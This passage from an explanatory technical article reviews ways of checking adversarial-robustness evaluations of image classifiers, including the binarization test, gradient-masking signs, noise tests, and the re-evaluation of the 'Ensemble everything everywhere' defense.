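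None of these signs can occur with a sound attack, so any one of them is enough to discredit an evaluation. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that take the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense isn't masking gradients.

Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is an existing defense, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights and learns the noise strength during adversarial training. They relied on its designers' report that PNI showed none of the five signs and didn't repeat the checks.

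The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Adversarial training alone gave 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding PNI raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with PNI fell to 44.5%, about six points below adversarial training alone, so the defense had actually reduced robustness. The attack used only ten steps, so the true accuracy of both networks under attack may be lower.

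The noise test would probably not have exposed PNI either. The underlying network is adversarially trained and keeps much of its robustness, so it might do well in noise compared with an undefended classifier. A tester would have to look for a difference of a few points between it and the same adversarially trained network without PNI. Averaging the attack over the defense's own noise is the better check here. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding it to the list, though they concede that it won't catch every case.

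### Planting an error for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the binarization test, which checks the attack instead of the classifier. The tester modifies the network so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the original attack on the modified network.

The tester draws random points around a picture x, some well inside the attacker's limit ε and others at exactly distance ε, and runs them all through the defended network up to its last layer. The tester then trains a new last layer that gives x and the inner points one label and the outer points another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every outer point is an error within the permitted distance of x. If it can't, the tester skips the picture. The layers that might mask gradients are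 unchanged, so an attack that fails because of them will probably fail on the modified network too.

The score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack uses. If that search does nearly as well, the planted errors are too easy to find, and a high score doesn't show that the attack is strong. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with the random search.

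Of the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, eleven scored below 95% on the test. One defense had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack, but the attack used to measure it found the planted error on only 4% of pictures. This happened because the code let the network's normalization layers keep changing during the attack. With those layers frozen and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

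Both flawed evaluations that passed did so for an identifiable reason. In one, the attack moved pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The modified network makes no mistakes on its starting pictures, so the test can't reveal this bug. Counting errors in noise avoids this bug because it uses true labels and no attack. In the other evaluation, random search found more than 75% of the planted errors, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

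A low score means that the attack's failure is no evidence of the defense's strength, but it doesn't show that the defense is weak. Four of the thirteen improved attacks scored below 95% even though they broke their defenses. The test needs adapting when a network doesn't end in a simple linear layer. For defenses with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues run it twice, once with planted errors that the detector accepts and once with planted errors that it rejects, because an attack that doesn't take the detector into account can pass the first version.

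### Between the average and the worst case

Random noise within the limit measures the average case, and an attack estimates the worst case. One measure in between is the share of pictures whose error rate under small random perturbations stays below a tolerance, such as 1% or one in a million. Another raises the loss under each random perturbation to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. If 999 perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives 5, the result is 0.10 for q = 1, 2.5 for q = 10 and 4.7 for q = 100.

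These measures describe how rare errors are, which matters for accidental disturbances, but they are poor checks on a claimed defense. For the flat boundary in the table above, a tolerance of 1% within ±8/255 requires a distance of 0.042, and a tolerance of one in a million requires 0.086. The falsely claimed defense has its boundary at 0.16, so it meets even the stricter tolerance, although true robustness requires 1.39. The power average has the same weakness when a tester estimates it by sampling, because the estimate cannot exceed the largest sampled loss.

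| Check | What it can reveal | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise, with controls | errors close to many noisy pictures | one classification per noisy copy | some robust networks do badly, noise-trained ones do well |
| Random points within the limit | errors that fill a noticeable part of the permitted region | 10,000 or more classifications per picture | misses almost all adversarial examples |
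| Five signs of masking | attacks with impossible results | several attacks per picture | PNI showed none of them |
| Binarization test | an attack too weak to find a known error | a small training run and another attack per picture | misses an attack aimed at the wrong label |
| Intermediate measures | how rare errors are under small disturbances | up to millions of classifications per picture | rare errors look like none |

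### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defense that combines several noisy resolutions of an image. It is a good case for comparing these checks because its designers took more precautions than most. They reported that their strongest model without adversarial training had 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses. They tested 128 images, so the standard error is about four percentage points.

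They also checked for gradient masking. The defense combines the predictions of different layers with a rule that ignores extreme votes. When they replaced part of that rule with a plain average, the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 model under attack fell from 58% to 39%. They argued that accuracy would have collapsed if the rule had been accidentally masking gradients. But the experiment left the random noise in place, and the noise can mask gradients too.

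The designers also offered visual evidence. Attacks on the model produced changes that people could interpret, such as a pear divided into two apples, and the designers suggested that models with this property tend to be robust. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, describes this as perhaps more convincing than the defense's success against standard attacks. Neither kind of evidence held up. The spiky loss surface suggested that the attack was weak, as did the attack's score of 60% on the binarization test, far below the 95% pass mark. The adaptive attack in the corrected version broke the CIFAR-10 model and cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%.

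The first version had claimed nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug in the attack, which ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its change within 8/255 but started from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Measuring the largest change in each finished image would have caught the bug.

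Fort's own attack, kept within the limit, left a stronger CIFAR-100 model with a preliminary accuracy above 20%, which is more than 14% but less than half of the 46% to 48% that the original paper reported for its models without adversarial training. He also argues that some successful attacks really change what a picture shows. At a lecture, the audience picked from a short list of labels and chose the same wrong ones as the model for two attacked pictures. This is only suggestive, because there were so few pictures and labels.

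Neither the designers nor the re-evaluation reported accuracy on noisy test pictures, so we don't know how the defense would have done in the noise test. It would probably have passed, because the designers trained their networks on pictures with added noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. If the 62% of CIFAR-10 pictures that survived AutoAttack were safe up to 8/255 and the boundaries were flat, accuracy at σ = 0.2 should be at least about 62%. But the network that Ford and colleagues trained only on noise, with no special defense, reached 62% at the heavier level of σ = 0.25. A good score would therefore have given no evidence that the defense worked, and the binarization test was the more useful check.

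### Noise accuracy in papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report accuracy in random noise, but for other purposes. Preble and colleagues (2026) present it as a second benefit of their defense, Räber and colleagues (2025) use it to judge the strength of an attack, and *PRBench* (2025) treats error under small random perturbations as a property to measure and improve. None of these papers compares a defended and an undefended classifier in heavy noise to check whether an attack missed errors.
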